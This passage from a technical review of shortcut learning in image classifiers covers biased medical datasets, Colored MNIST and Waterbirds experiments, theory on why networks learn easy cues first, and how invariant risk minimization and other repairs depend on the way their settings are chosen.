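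In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted the cue in an existing measurement, the patient's weight at admission. They added random noise whose average depended on whether the patient died, and reversed the direction in the South. With models picked on the training regions, ERM scored 0.388 and 0.556 at the weaker setting and 0.209 and 0.244 at the stronger one. The higher score in each pair comes from training regions that differed more from each other. (The paper's text and its results table disagree about the size of those differences.)

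In a third experiment, the researchers created a correlation between gender and death by leaving patients out. Among the patients they kept from the Midwest, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, and the other training regions had similar imbalances. They reversed the pattern in the South, where 10% of the men and 50% of the women they kept died. ERM's AUC was 0.766 without gender in the patient records and 0.652 with it. Even this very strong correlation did not push ERM below chance, perhaps because gender alone predicts the outcome less accurately than a nearly perfect copy of the outcome does.

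### Varying disease rates between hospitals

Zech and colleagues used selection in a similar way to study their pneumonia model. Pneumonia rates in the full data from their two training hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, differed so much that ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. To test whether this difference affected the model, they drew training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

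When pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, a model trained on X-rays from both did about as well on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, as on new X-rays from the first two (P = 0.88 for the difference). When pneumonia was ten times as common at one of the two, the model did better on new X-rays from them than the model trained with equal rates, whichever hospital had the higher rate (P < 0.001 for Mount Sinai and P = 0.002 for the National Institutes of Health). It did not do better on the X-rays from Indiana.

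A tenfold difference in pneumonia rates makes the hospital a considerable cue. If both hospitals supply the same number of images and pneumonia is rare, the hospital with the higher rate supplies ten of every eleven pneumonia cases but only about half of the other images. Ranking images by hospital alone would then give an AUC of about 0.70. As with the colored digits, strengthening the cue improved the internal score without making the model better at the intended task. Unlike color, the hospital cue was already in the data, and the researchers controlled only its strength.

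Newer medical work suggests that the choice of cue can matter as much as its strength. *SpurBreast* (2025) is a collection of breast MRI datasets in which researchers correlated different scan features with the labels. When the feature was the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment, validation accuracy came close to 100% within a few passes through the data, but test accuracy was about 50%. With features the researchers classed as weak cues, test accuracy stayed above 70%.

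## Why a model learns one feature and neglects another

A cue that matches the label 99% of the time can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on unbiased data or barely affect it, depending on which feature is the label and which is the cue. Nam and colleagues showed this by training networks on the same kind of biased images with the roles of the two features swapped. On colored digits with 99% of images following the color-digit pairing, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on unbiased test data, while one trained to name the color, with the digit as the cue, scored 99.97%.

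| Images | Target | Cue | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Digit | Color | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored digits | Color | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Object | Type of damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Type of damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The strength of the correlation can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions. Color predicts the digit 99% of the time, and the digit predicts the color 99% of the time. The target feature also determines the label completely in every row, so the network never needs the cue. (Binary Colored MNIST is different, because its label noise makes color the better predictor.)

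Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a network trained on the biased data does worse on the unbiased test than one trained on unbiased data, and benign otherwise. They propose that a bias is malignant only when the cue is easier to learn than the target. The table fits this explanation, but they infer which feature is easier mainly from which bias is malignant. Testing the explanation requires setting or measuring difficulty separately.

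Each feature can also harm learning of the other. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests this in Waterbirds by swapping the target and the cue. With the bird as the target and the background as the cue, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% after training on balanced data to 73.8% when the two were aligned in 95% of training images. With the roles swapped, it fell from 93.2% to 77.4%. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have made the two features about equally easy to learn. Worst-group accuracy is also more sensitive than the average that Nam and colleagues report. Still, the result suggests treating malignancy as a matter of degree.

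### The order of learning

Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting images. When the cue is the easier feature, the loss on aligned images quickly drops to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting images first rises and starts to fall only after the aligned loss is close to zero. When the target is the easier feature, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

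The loss on conflicting images rises because the network can lower its average loss by relying on color. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. An untrained network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 on every image. At 99% alignment, the best rule based only on color gives the matching digit a probability of 0.99 and divides the other 0.01 among the remaining nine. Its loss is 0.01 on aligned images and 6.8 on conflicting ones. The average falls from 2.3 to 0.08, so color alone can remove 97% of the loss before the network learns anything about shape.

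The repair that Nam and colleagues propose depends on this order. It trains two networks side by side. For the first, it multiplies each example's gradient (the change in the parameters that the example calls for) by p^q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer and q is between 0 and 1. Examples that the network already gets right therefore count for more, which strengthens its reliance on the cue. The second network learns from examples weighted by

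W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

If the first network has a loss of 5 on a conflicting digit and the second has a loss of 0.5, the digit's weight is 0.91. An aligned digit with losses of 0.01 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.02.

### A case with a proof

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a small network learns an easy cue first. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the cue, which matches the label in a share 1 − λ of examples, called the alignment rate. The other numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples.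 Every batch is new, so the network can't memorize the examples where the cue and label disagree.

The cue is easier to learn here because it predicts the label by itself, while neither of the first two numbers is any use for predicting the label without the other. A weight on the cue improves a neuron's predictions immediately, but a weight on the first number helps only if the neuron also has a suitable weight on the second.

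Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's cue weight takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output. In the second, the cue weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal can grow at a similar proportional rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the second phase, the network's answer matches the cue on almost every input.

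The third phase takes up most of training. Each example now changes the parameters in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. The network is confidently right on aligned examples, so they contribute very little. Conflicting examples each contribute a lot, but there are too few to compensate. The cue weights keep growing slowly, while the signal almost stops growing.

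According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends with high probability to 1 on aligned examples and to 0 on conflicting examples. The network reaches this state after about as much training as it would need to learn XOR if there were no cue.

The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so conflicting examples must become rarer as the inputs get longer. A benchmark with a fixed alignment rate doesn't meet this condition, although the analysis of the first two phases still applies. The theorem also doesn't cover longer training.

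LaBonte and Muthukumar report what they call preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal when λ is constant. They simulated networks with ten neurons and inputs of length 100. When λ was large enough, the cue weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500, while others kept the cue.

They also analyze an idealized version with a single neuron. The cue weight first settles at √γ, where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), and the signal weight then grows at the rate

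R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ.

The table applies this formula to rates common in benchmarks, assuming a signal weight that starts at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05.

| Alignment rate | Growth rate R | Steps until the signal overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 250 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 370 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 1,180 |
| 99.5% | 0.05 | 2,070 |

In this idealized case, the network takes more than five times as long to learn the signal when the alignment rate rises from 95% to 99.5%, but it still learns it. A network training on a fixed dataset may not, because it can memorize the few conflicting examples first.

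### When the phases overlap

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied the difficulty of both features. Its inputs are also lists of +1s and −1s, and its first type of feature is a parity, the product of k chosen entries in the list. Changing the sign of any one of these entries changes the sign of the parity, so a parity gets much harder to learn as k grows. XOR is a parity of two entries, apart from its sign, and the cue in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model is a parity of one.

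If the cue uses s of the n inputs and the intended feature uses c of them, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that the cue's initial gradient is larger by a factor of roughly

(2ρ − 1) × n^((c − s)/2).

For XOR with a one-input cue, this factor is about √n at high alignment rates, which agrees with the √d advantage in the proof. If both features use the same number of inputs, the factor is 2ρ − 1, which is below 1, so the intended feature gets the stronger initial push.

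Once the network has learned the cue, it learns the intended feature at 4ρ(1 − ρ) times the normal speed, where ρ is the alignment rate. This is because each example contributes in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. That probability is 1 − ρ for aligned examples, which make up a share ρ of the data, and ρ for conflicting examples, which make up the remaining 1 − ρ. The contributions add up to 2ρ(1 − ρ), compared with ½ when the cue is uninformative. The speed is 64% of normal at an alignment rate of 80%, 19% at 95%, and 4% at 99%.

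In experiments with a two-layer network, the time needed to learn the intended feature hardly changed until the alignment rate reached about 80%, then rose steeply. The formula describes a smoother decline. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cue's initial gradient exceeds that of the intended feature only above some rate, and that neurons devoted to a strong cue are harder to retrain. Given unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even at 99% alignment. With fixed datasets, slower learning led to lower final accuracy. This may partly explain why accuracy on colored digits falls steadily as the number of conflicting images shrinks.

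Even cues almost as complex as the intended feature slowed learning considerably and disrupted the order that Nam and colleagues observed. Qiu and colleagues tested this with staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on) and take the sign of the total. A network learns the terms one after another. If the cue and the intended feature are both staircases, the network can learn terms of both at the same time, so there may be no stage at which it has learned only the cue.

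This is a problem for repair methods that treat a network's early mistakes as a sign that an example is conflicting. Qiu and colleagues tried such methods on a hard staircase dataset with 90% alignment and on pictures of cats and dogs, with trucks and cars as the cue, with 95% alignment. The overlap between flagged and truly conflicting examples, measured as the number that were both divided by the number that were either, stayed below 0.5. Networks retrained with extra copies of the flagged examples had a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the staircases and 53% on the pictures.

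Repair methods based on a model's early mistakes identified conflicting examples well in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks favor these methods because the cues in them are much simpler than the intended features. A benchmark builder who wants to test such a method should therefore include a cue that is nearly as hard to learn as the intended feature.

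### What a network encodes and what it uses

A network may do badly on conflicting images even though it has learned the intended feature. Its last layer is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If those features describe both the digit and the color, large weights on the color can still determine the answer.

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with ERM, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted new weights for that layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the label were unrelated. Their colored-digit dataset has five classes, each covering two digits, and five colors.

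| Alignment rate | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95% alignment, retraining the last layer on balanced data recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. The balanced data makes the comparison with ERM not entirely fair, but because the earlier layers were frozen, the data could only change how the network combined features it already had. The earlier layers must therefore have carried good information about the digits.

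The result at 100% is harder to interpret because features that a network learns for one task can happen to be useful for another. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with Dominoes, a set of images with an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half as the cue and a harder item in the bottom half as the target. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then retrained its last layer to classify the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% when the bottom halves showed other digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs of cars and trucks.

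Networks trained on both halves at 95% or 99% alignment beat these figures after retraining, so they had learned something about the targets. At 100% alignment, they clearly beat the figures only on the digits, scoring about 99%. The 77.3% for colored digits would need a similar control to count as evidence that the network had learned shape from fully aligned data.

Prior training also matters. On Waterbirds, the networks that scored 73.8% and 38.4% on their worst group (at 95% and 100% alignment) both scored about 94% when the birds appeared on a plain gray background. They clearly could recognize the birds, but they may not have learned this from the biased images. In a separate experiment, features learned from ImageNet alone gave 88.7% on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. The same retraining improved a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA,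 which has far more training images, it improved a network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%. The colored digits and CelebA are therefore better evidence than Waterbirds that biased training itself can teach the intended feature.

Qiu and colleagues found a likely reason that retraining works. In their networks, mostly separate groups of neurons handled the cue and the intended feature. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight on neurons for the intended feature was 1.6 times the weight on cue neurons before retraining. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, and even retraining on the biased data raised it to 3.6. Networks trained on photographs seem to divide similarly. In one trained on Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for recognizing the bird and 72 for recognizing the background, with only 6 in both groups.

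De Moura Matos and colleagues found that part of an ordinarily trained network can be less biased than the whole, even without the further training that gave their best results. They kept the original parameters fixed and learned only which neurons or filters to switch off. On Biased MNIST, this alone raised accuracy on unbiased data by 7 points at 99% alignment, with 21% of the parameters removed, and by 25 points at 99.7% alignment, with 35% removed. Removing filters at random, or removing those with the smallest weights, never beat the original network, so making the network smaller does not explain the gain.

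The search needs no balanced training data, but it uses a label for each image's cue and gives extra weight to conflicting images. It was less successful on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by 8 points at 95% alignment, but at 99% it fell by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. The method can work only if the trained network already contains a suitable subnetwork.

These experiments and the XOR theorem give different accounts of failure on conflicting examples. In the theorem, the signal weights stay small because the cue stops them from growing. In the colored digits at 99.5% alignment, the network gets none of its worst group right, yet it still contains much of the information about shape. Both accounts can be right, because the theorem assumes that conflicting examples become vanishingly rare and covers a limited amount of training. A benchmark's user can't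 tell from a low score on conflicting images which kind of failure has occurred, but retraining the last layer can help distinguish them.

### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that people often combine when they call a feature "strong". A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets in which they could vary each property independently.

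Each example starts as two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the cue. The sign of the intended feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the cue matches it at most that often. Multiplying each number by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor gives two vectors, and the input is their sum. Raising the cue's amplification factor makes the cue more available but not more predictive.

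Because both features carry some information about the label, an ideal classifier would use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on the cue than an ideal classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They preferred a sufficiently amplified cue even when it was less predictive, with an excess reliance of 0.53 in one example.

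The researchers also derived a rule for a simplified model of very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. The rule predicts only which feature has more influence, and it rests on several approximations, so 1.24 is not a reliable threshold for real networks.

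Enlarging a feature in an image works like amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on pictures containing a colored square (the intended feature) and a colored circle (the cue). When both colors were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle as its size increased. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied more on the circle than on the square, even when the circle's color was less predictive.

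They then returned to Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting images fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the birds, deleting patches of the background, and turning the background gray each raised accuracy on those images. Two versions of Waterbirds with the same alignment rate could therefore give different results if one had larger birds.

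In other settings, availability and predictivity can be hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a cue rose as the researchers strengthened its correlation with the label. A measurement taken after training on biased data may therefore partly reflect the alignment rate. The paper also reports that the large number of landbirds in Waterbirds acted as another shortcut, and that its availability measure can miss a cue if the network learns a different one sooner.

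### Network size and regularization

The accounts disagree about whether larger networks rely more on cues. Hermann and colleagues found that excess reliance on the cue increased with network depth. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* reports that models with more capacity were more robust when the difficulty of the task was fixed. It also reports that models of a fixed size relied more on the cue as the boundary between the classes became more complex.

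The intended features may explain the difference. In the main experiments by Hermann and colleagues, even a linear classifier could use the intended feature, so representing it did not require extra layers. When the correct boundary is complicated, a small model may be unable to represent it and therefore rely on the cue, in which case adding capacity can help. Neither result supports a general rule about model size.

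Results on linear models also conflict. Hermann and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a linear network is not biased toward the more available feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that a linear model can rely on a cue when trained with regularization, here a penalty on the squared weights. It also proves that the expected reliance is zero without the penalty, given enough data.

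A small example shows how the penalty does this. Suppose shape and color each take the values +1 and −1, shape always equals the label, and color matches it 95% of the time. Linear regression without a penalty gives shape a weight of 1 and color a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best solution gives shape about 0.73 and color about 0.23. Two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight, and because color nearly duplicates shape, splitting the weight between them loses little accuracy. The model still correctly classifies every image whose color conflicts with its shape, but with less confidence.

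Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss falls in a range where a larger penalty makes the model rely more on the cue. A researcher who chooses the penalty using ordinary held-out data will therefore tend to pick a model that uses the cue. Bombari and Mondelli extend the analysis to networks whose first layer is random and fixed. They find that these networks behave like linear regression with an additional penalty that depends on the network's width, so they can rely on a cue even without explicit regularization.

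## Judging a repair: invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST

In binary Colored MNIST, shape is equally reliable in both training environments, but color is more reliable in one than in the other. ERM does not use this difference. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the repair Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset for, uses it by searching for a predictor that is optimal in each environment separately. This should rule out color, because the best way to use color differs between the environments.

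Researchers have since tested IRM with less label noise, different rules for choosing its settings, and other causes of the link between color and label. Because the results vary so much, IRM is a useful case for learning how to judge any repair.

### From the idea to a training objective

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a network into a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) minimizes the total loss over the training environments, on the condition that the same w is optimal in all of them.

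If Φ passes on only the color, the best classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single w meets the condition. If Φ passes on only the shape, that probability is 75% in both environments, so a single w does meet it. Passing on both features fails because, when shape and color agree, the label they indicate is right 92% of the time in the first environment and 96% in the second.

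Enforcing this condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment again each time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids this by treating the whole network as Φ and multiplying its output by a number w that stays fixed at 1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Rᵉ(Φ) is the average loss in environment e. With λ = 0, only this term remains, and the method is ordinary ERM. The derivative measures how the loss in that environment would change if all the network's outputs were scaled up slightly. It is zero when no rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss. λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a nonzero derivative.

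The two-bit model of the dataset illustrates how the penalty works. With half the squared error as the loss, a network that outputs 0.7 times the color has a derivative of +0.07 in the first environment, where it is overconfident, and −0.07 in the second, where it is underconfident. A network that outputs 0.5 times the shape has a derivative of 0 in both.

The color network has a lower total loss than the shape network, 0.51 against 0.75, but its two squared derivatives add up to 0.0098. The shape network therefore has a lower objective value than this color network only if λ is above about 24. Like the shape network, a network that always outputs 0 has no penalty, but its total loss is 1, so its objective value is higher than the shape network's.

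Over ten runs, IRM averaged 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where ERM had scored 17.1%. The IRM scores are roughly what we would expect if the network gave the label indicated by the shape on 91% of images where shape and color agree and 85% of images where they disagree. A network that ignored color would do this equally often in both cases, and the grayscale control does it about 96% of the time. IRM's network therefore relied mainly on shape, but it read shapes less accurately than the control and probably still used color a little.

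### Less label noise, worse extrapolation

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the right predictor for a family of linear problems, given enough sufficiently different environments. Colored MNIST is not in that family, because flipping a label does not add independent noise to it. Kamath and colleagues therefore analyzed the two-bit model directly. They confirmed that the practical version of IRM learns the shape rule at the original settings, but found nearby settings where it doesn't.

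Their counterexample is the case already discussed for ERM, with 10% label noise and color flip rates of 20% and 25% in training and 90% in the test. The table gives each predictor's outputs, with positive values favoring the label that the digit's shape indicates. The row for the practical version gives its solution for infinite λ.

| Predictor | Output when shape and color agree | Output when they disagree | Loss in the two training environments | Test loss |
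|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical version of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| True invariant predictor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version depends on color more than ERM does, and raising λ from zero increases that dependence. Its accuracy stays at 90%, the same as ERM's, so the difference appears only in the loss.

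The penalty is at fault because it measures only whether multiplying every output by the same number would reduce the loss. In both training environments, the practical version's predictor is slightly too confident when shape and color agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling up all its outputs would increase the first error and reduce the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. This predictor would fail the full IRM condition, which allows the classifier to adjust the two outputs separately.

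More environments of the same kind don't solve the problem. If a is the output when the features agree, b is the output when they disagree, and β is the color flip rate, the derivative is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so any a and b that satisfy the equation at two flip rates satisfy it at all of them. There are four solutions: always predicting 0, the shape rule, the predictor in the table, and that same predictor with a and b swapped. The practical version picks the solution with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that it picks the shape rule only if the average flip rate is between 0.29 and 0.71.

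The two unwanted solutions do not exist in the original benchmark, where label noise is 25% and the only solutions are the shape rule and always outputting 0. Solving the same equations for other levels of label noise α shows that the unwanted solutions exist only if 1 − 8α + 8α² ≥ 0, which for noise below 50% means α of at most about 14.6%. A researcher who developed the method only on the original version could easily conclude that the penalty enforces invariance, when the label noise had removed the unwanted solutions.

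The problem is milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 small networks per method, with random settings. On the original dataset, IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the counterexample, the two were about equal, although in theory IRMv1 should do worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed the grayscale image and the color separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

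Sampling error is another difficulty. With a finite number of images, the measured rates differ slightly from the true ones, so even the relationship between shape and label appears to vary between environments. When Kamath and colleagues changed the rates in three training environments by at most 0.005, the only predictor that satisfied the exact version of the penalty was the one that always outputs 0. In practice, λ must therefore be large enough to discourage the use of color but small enough to tolerate sampling error. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

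### Which data may choose the settings

Researchers usually try several combinations of settings, such as λ, the learning rate and the stopping point, and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. On a biased benchmark, images held out from the training data contain the same misleading cue as the rest, but choosing settings on test images uses information that the method is supposed to do without. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original IRM result used test data to choose settings. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but did not tune ERM the same way.

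Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine methods under three selection rules. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. The table shows accuracy on the reversed Colored MNIST test.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best of the other seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
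| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the other | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.8% |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% | 50.2% |

IRM outperforms ERM only when the settings are chosen using test data. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out training images fails because a color rule scores 85% on those images, while a perfect shape rule scores 75%. Even if one of the 20 trained networks has learned shape, this selection method will normally discard it.

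The second rule tests each candidate in an environment it has not trained on, but color still matches the label 80% or 90% of the time there, so predicting from color again averages 85% accuracy. Leaving out one of the two environments also leaves IRM with only one to train on and nothing to compare it with.

Under the third rule, IRM beats ERM by 35 points. This is a fairer figure than the 50 points in the original paper, because both methods had the same access to test data. ERM gains 20 points from this access. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid way to benchmark methods. They allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test environment and did not use the results to decide when to stop training. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings and disclose any use of test data.

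Their main results table is easy to misread because it averages three scores, one with each environment held out as the test. ERM averages 52.0% under the first rule, but its three scores are 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. In the two easier cases, the training data includes the reversed environment, so color does little to predict the label in the pooled images and ERM learns shape.

When training stops can alone decide the outcome of a repair. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues found this with a different method in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020). Their method tells the network which color each image has and penalizes features that reveal anything about the color that the label doesn't already reveal. They trained it on fives, sixes and nines, with two colors for each digit. For a while, the networks recognized digits about equally well in any color. With further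 training, they often began to rely on the training colors.

| Data used to choose the network | Same colors as in training | New colors | Training colors on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colors as in training | 100% | 79.77% | 34.31% |
| New colors | 96.01% | 96.39% | 95.93% |

Choosing a network by its performance on familiar colors favored one that had trained for too long. Choosing by performance on new colors lowered accuracy on familiar colors by 4 points but raised it on swapped colors by more than 60, even though the swapped colors weren't used to make the choice. A validation set with new colors may therefore be a reasonable compromise when a researcher can make one, but making it requires knowing what the cue is.

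Galstyan and colleagues also tried IRM on a two-digit version, and it did no better than ERM, probably because of how they built the environments. In one attempt, each digit appeared in its two colors at a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. But each color still belonged to only one digit, so color identified the digit perfectly in both environments. A rule based on color was therefore invariant, and IRM would not penalize it.

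### Ordinary training before the repair

Many researchers train a network with ERM before switching on a penalty such as IRM's, so they also have to choose how long this first stage lasts. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on Colored MNIST with first stages of 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the data). They tried five penalty weights for each method and used the test data to pick the best weight and stopping point.

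Without ordinary training first, all nine methods failed at all five weights. Some ordinary training helped, but the best amount differed between methods, and too much could reduce accuracy by more than 20%. Even the best results were below the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained only on shape. In a separate comparison, IRMv1 averaged 54.0% from a random start and 68.9% after ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues then started six methods from a network that had already learned shape, using the largest penalty weight they had tried for each. Test accuracy still fell as training continued, because the networks drifted toward color. For IRMv1, some drift is unavoidable at any finite penalty weight λ. The penalty is at its minimum when the network follows the shape rule exactly, so a tiny step toward color barely changes the penalty but reduces the ordinary loss. A penalty strong enough to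 hold a good solution in place can also be too strong for a network to learn from a random start.

The right amount of ordinary training also depends on the version of the dataset. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the researchers stopped ERM after 150 epochs on ColoredMNIST-025, because longer training severely reduced performance, but ran it for 500 epochs on ColoredMNIST-01. Reporting only the penalty weight therefore omits a choice that could determine the result.

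### When invariance beats ordinary training

IRM's benefit also depends on why color and label are correlated. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares the original dataset with three variants that produce the correlation in other ways.

In the selection variant, the researchers gave each digit a random color and then kept the image with a probability that depended on whether digit and color matched. The labels are correct, so shape determines the label in every environment.

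In the confounded variant, the color depends on whether the label is wrong. Each color is equally common with both labels, so a rule that used only color would do no better than guessing, and an alignment rate can't describe this cue. Combined with shape, however, color helps identify which labels are wrong. In the environment with the strongest link, 75% of the images in one of the two colors have wrong labels, compared with only 4% of the images in that color in the test environment.

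The hybrid variant colors 80% of images by the original method and 20% by the confounded one. The table gives test errors, averaged over ten trials, after training on 60,000 images.

| Version | What the color depends on | ERM error | IRM error | Error of a perfect shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Nothing, but matching images are more likely to remain | 8.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Original | The recorded label | 72.0% | 32.8% | 25% |
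| Confounded | Whether the label is wrong | 67.6% | 44.9% | 25% |
| Hybrid | Either of the previous two | 59.7% | 32.8% | 25% |

IRM beat ERM in the three versions where the relation between the whole image and its label changes from one environment to another. In the selection variant, this relation stays the same, so ERM can learn shape from enough data, and neither method was consistently better across five training set sizes. In the accompanying theory, which covers linear and polynomial problems, ERM likewise keeps using the cue even with unlimited data if the relation varies, while the two methods need similar amounts of data if it doesn't.

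The advantage also requires a lot of data. On the original version, the error rates of IRM and ERM were within a point of each other at 1,000 and 5,000 images. IRM's error was 60% at 10,000 images, 50% at 30,000 and 33% at 60,000, while ERM's never fell below 69%. With 5,000 images, or 2,500 per environment, the sampling error in each color rate is below one percentage point, so difficulty detecting the difference between the rates can't be the whole reason IRM did no better than ERM. Memorization may be part of the reason, because a network that has memorized its training labels has almost no loss in either environment, so the penalty has little effect.

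These researchers chose λ using held-out training data, the same rule that gave Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz a score of 10.1%, yet their IRM networks reached 67% accuracy on the original version. This is probably because they considered only four values of λ, all between 10,000 and 100,000. These values all impose a heavy penalty, so none of the networks they could choose from was close to ordinary ERM. The range of settings searched can therefore matter as much as the rule for choosing among them, and someone who already knows the right answer can easily pick a favorable range.

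### What a repair must be told

IRM needs to know which environment each training image came from. Other repairs need different information. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods for correcting a network that already relies on a cue and describes the information they need. It does not test IRM.

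| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Trains with more weight on groups with high loss | Group labels and examples from every group |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels and examples from every group |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction that represents the cue from the network's features | Labels for the cue on some images, and a class that appears both with and without it |
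| RR-ClArC | Retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction | The same as P-ClArC |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited images to the training data | A teacher that can judge the edited images |

CFKD uses an image generator to edit each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. The teacher, either a person or an unbiased model, then decides whether the edited picture belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the edit probably changed only the cue, so the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label. This creates the conflicting examples that the data lacks, so the method can work even when the original alignment rate is 100%. The other four methods can't, because they need real conflicting examples to compare.

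Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using little data and very strong correlations, and by choosing settings on validation data with the same imbalance as the training data. Earlier studies often validated on data with plenty of examples that conflict with the correlation, which makes tuning easier than it would be in practice.

When conflicting examples are scarce, the choice of settings becomes unreliable. If a validation set has 1,000 images, two equally common classes and 98% alignment, each conflicting group has only 10 images. If a model's true accuracy on such a group is 70%, the measured value has a standard error of about 14 points. A researcher who compares 20 combinations of settings may well pick one that scored best by chance. Deep feature reweighting is also limited because it can take no more images from any group than the smallest group contains, so here it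 would retrain the last layer on 40 images.

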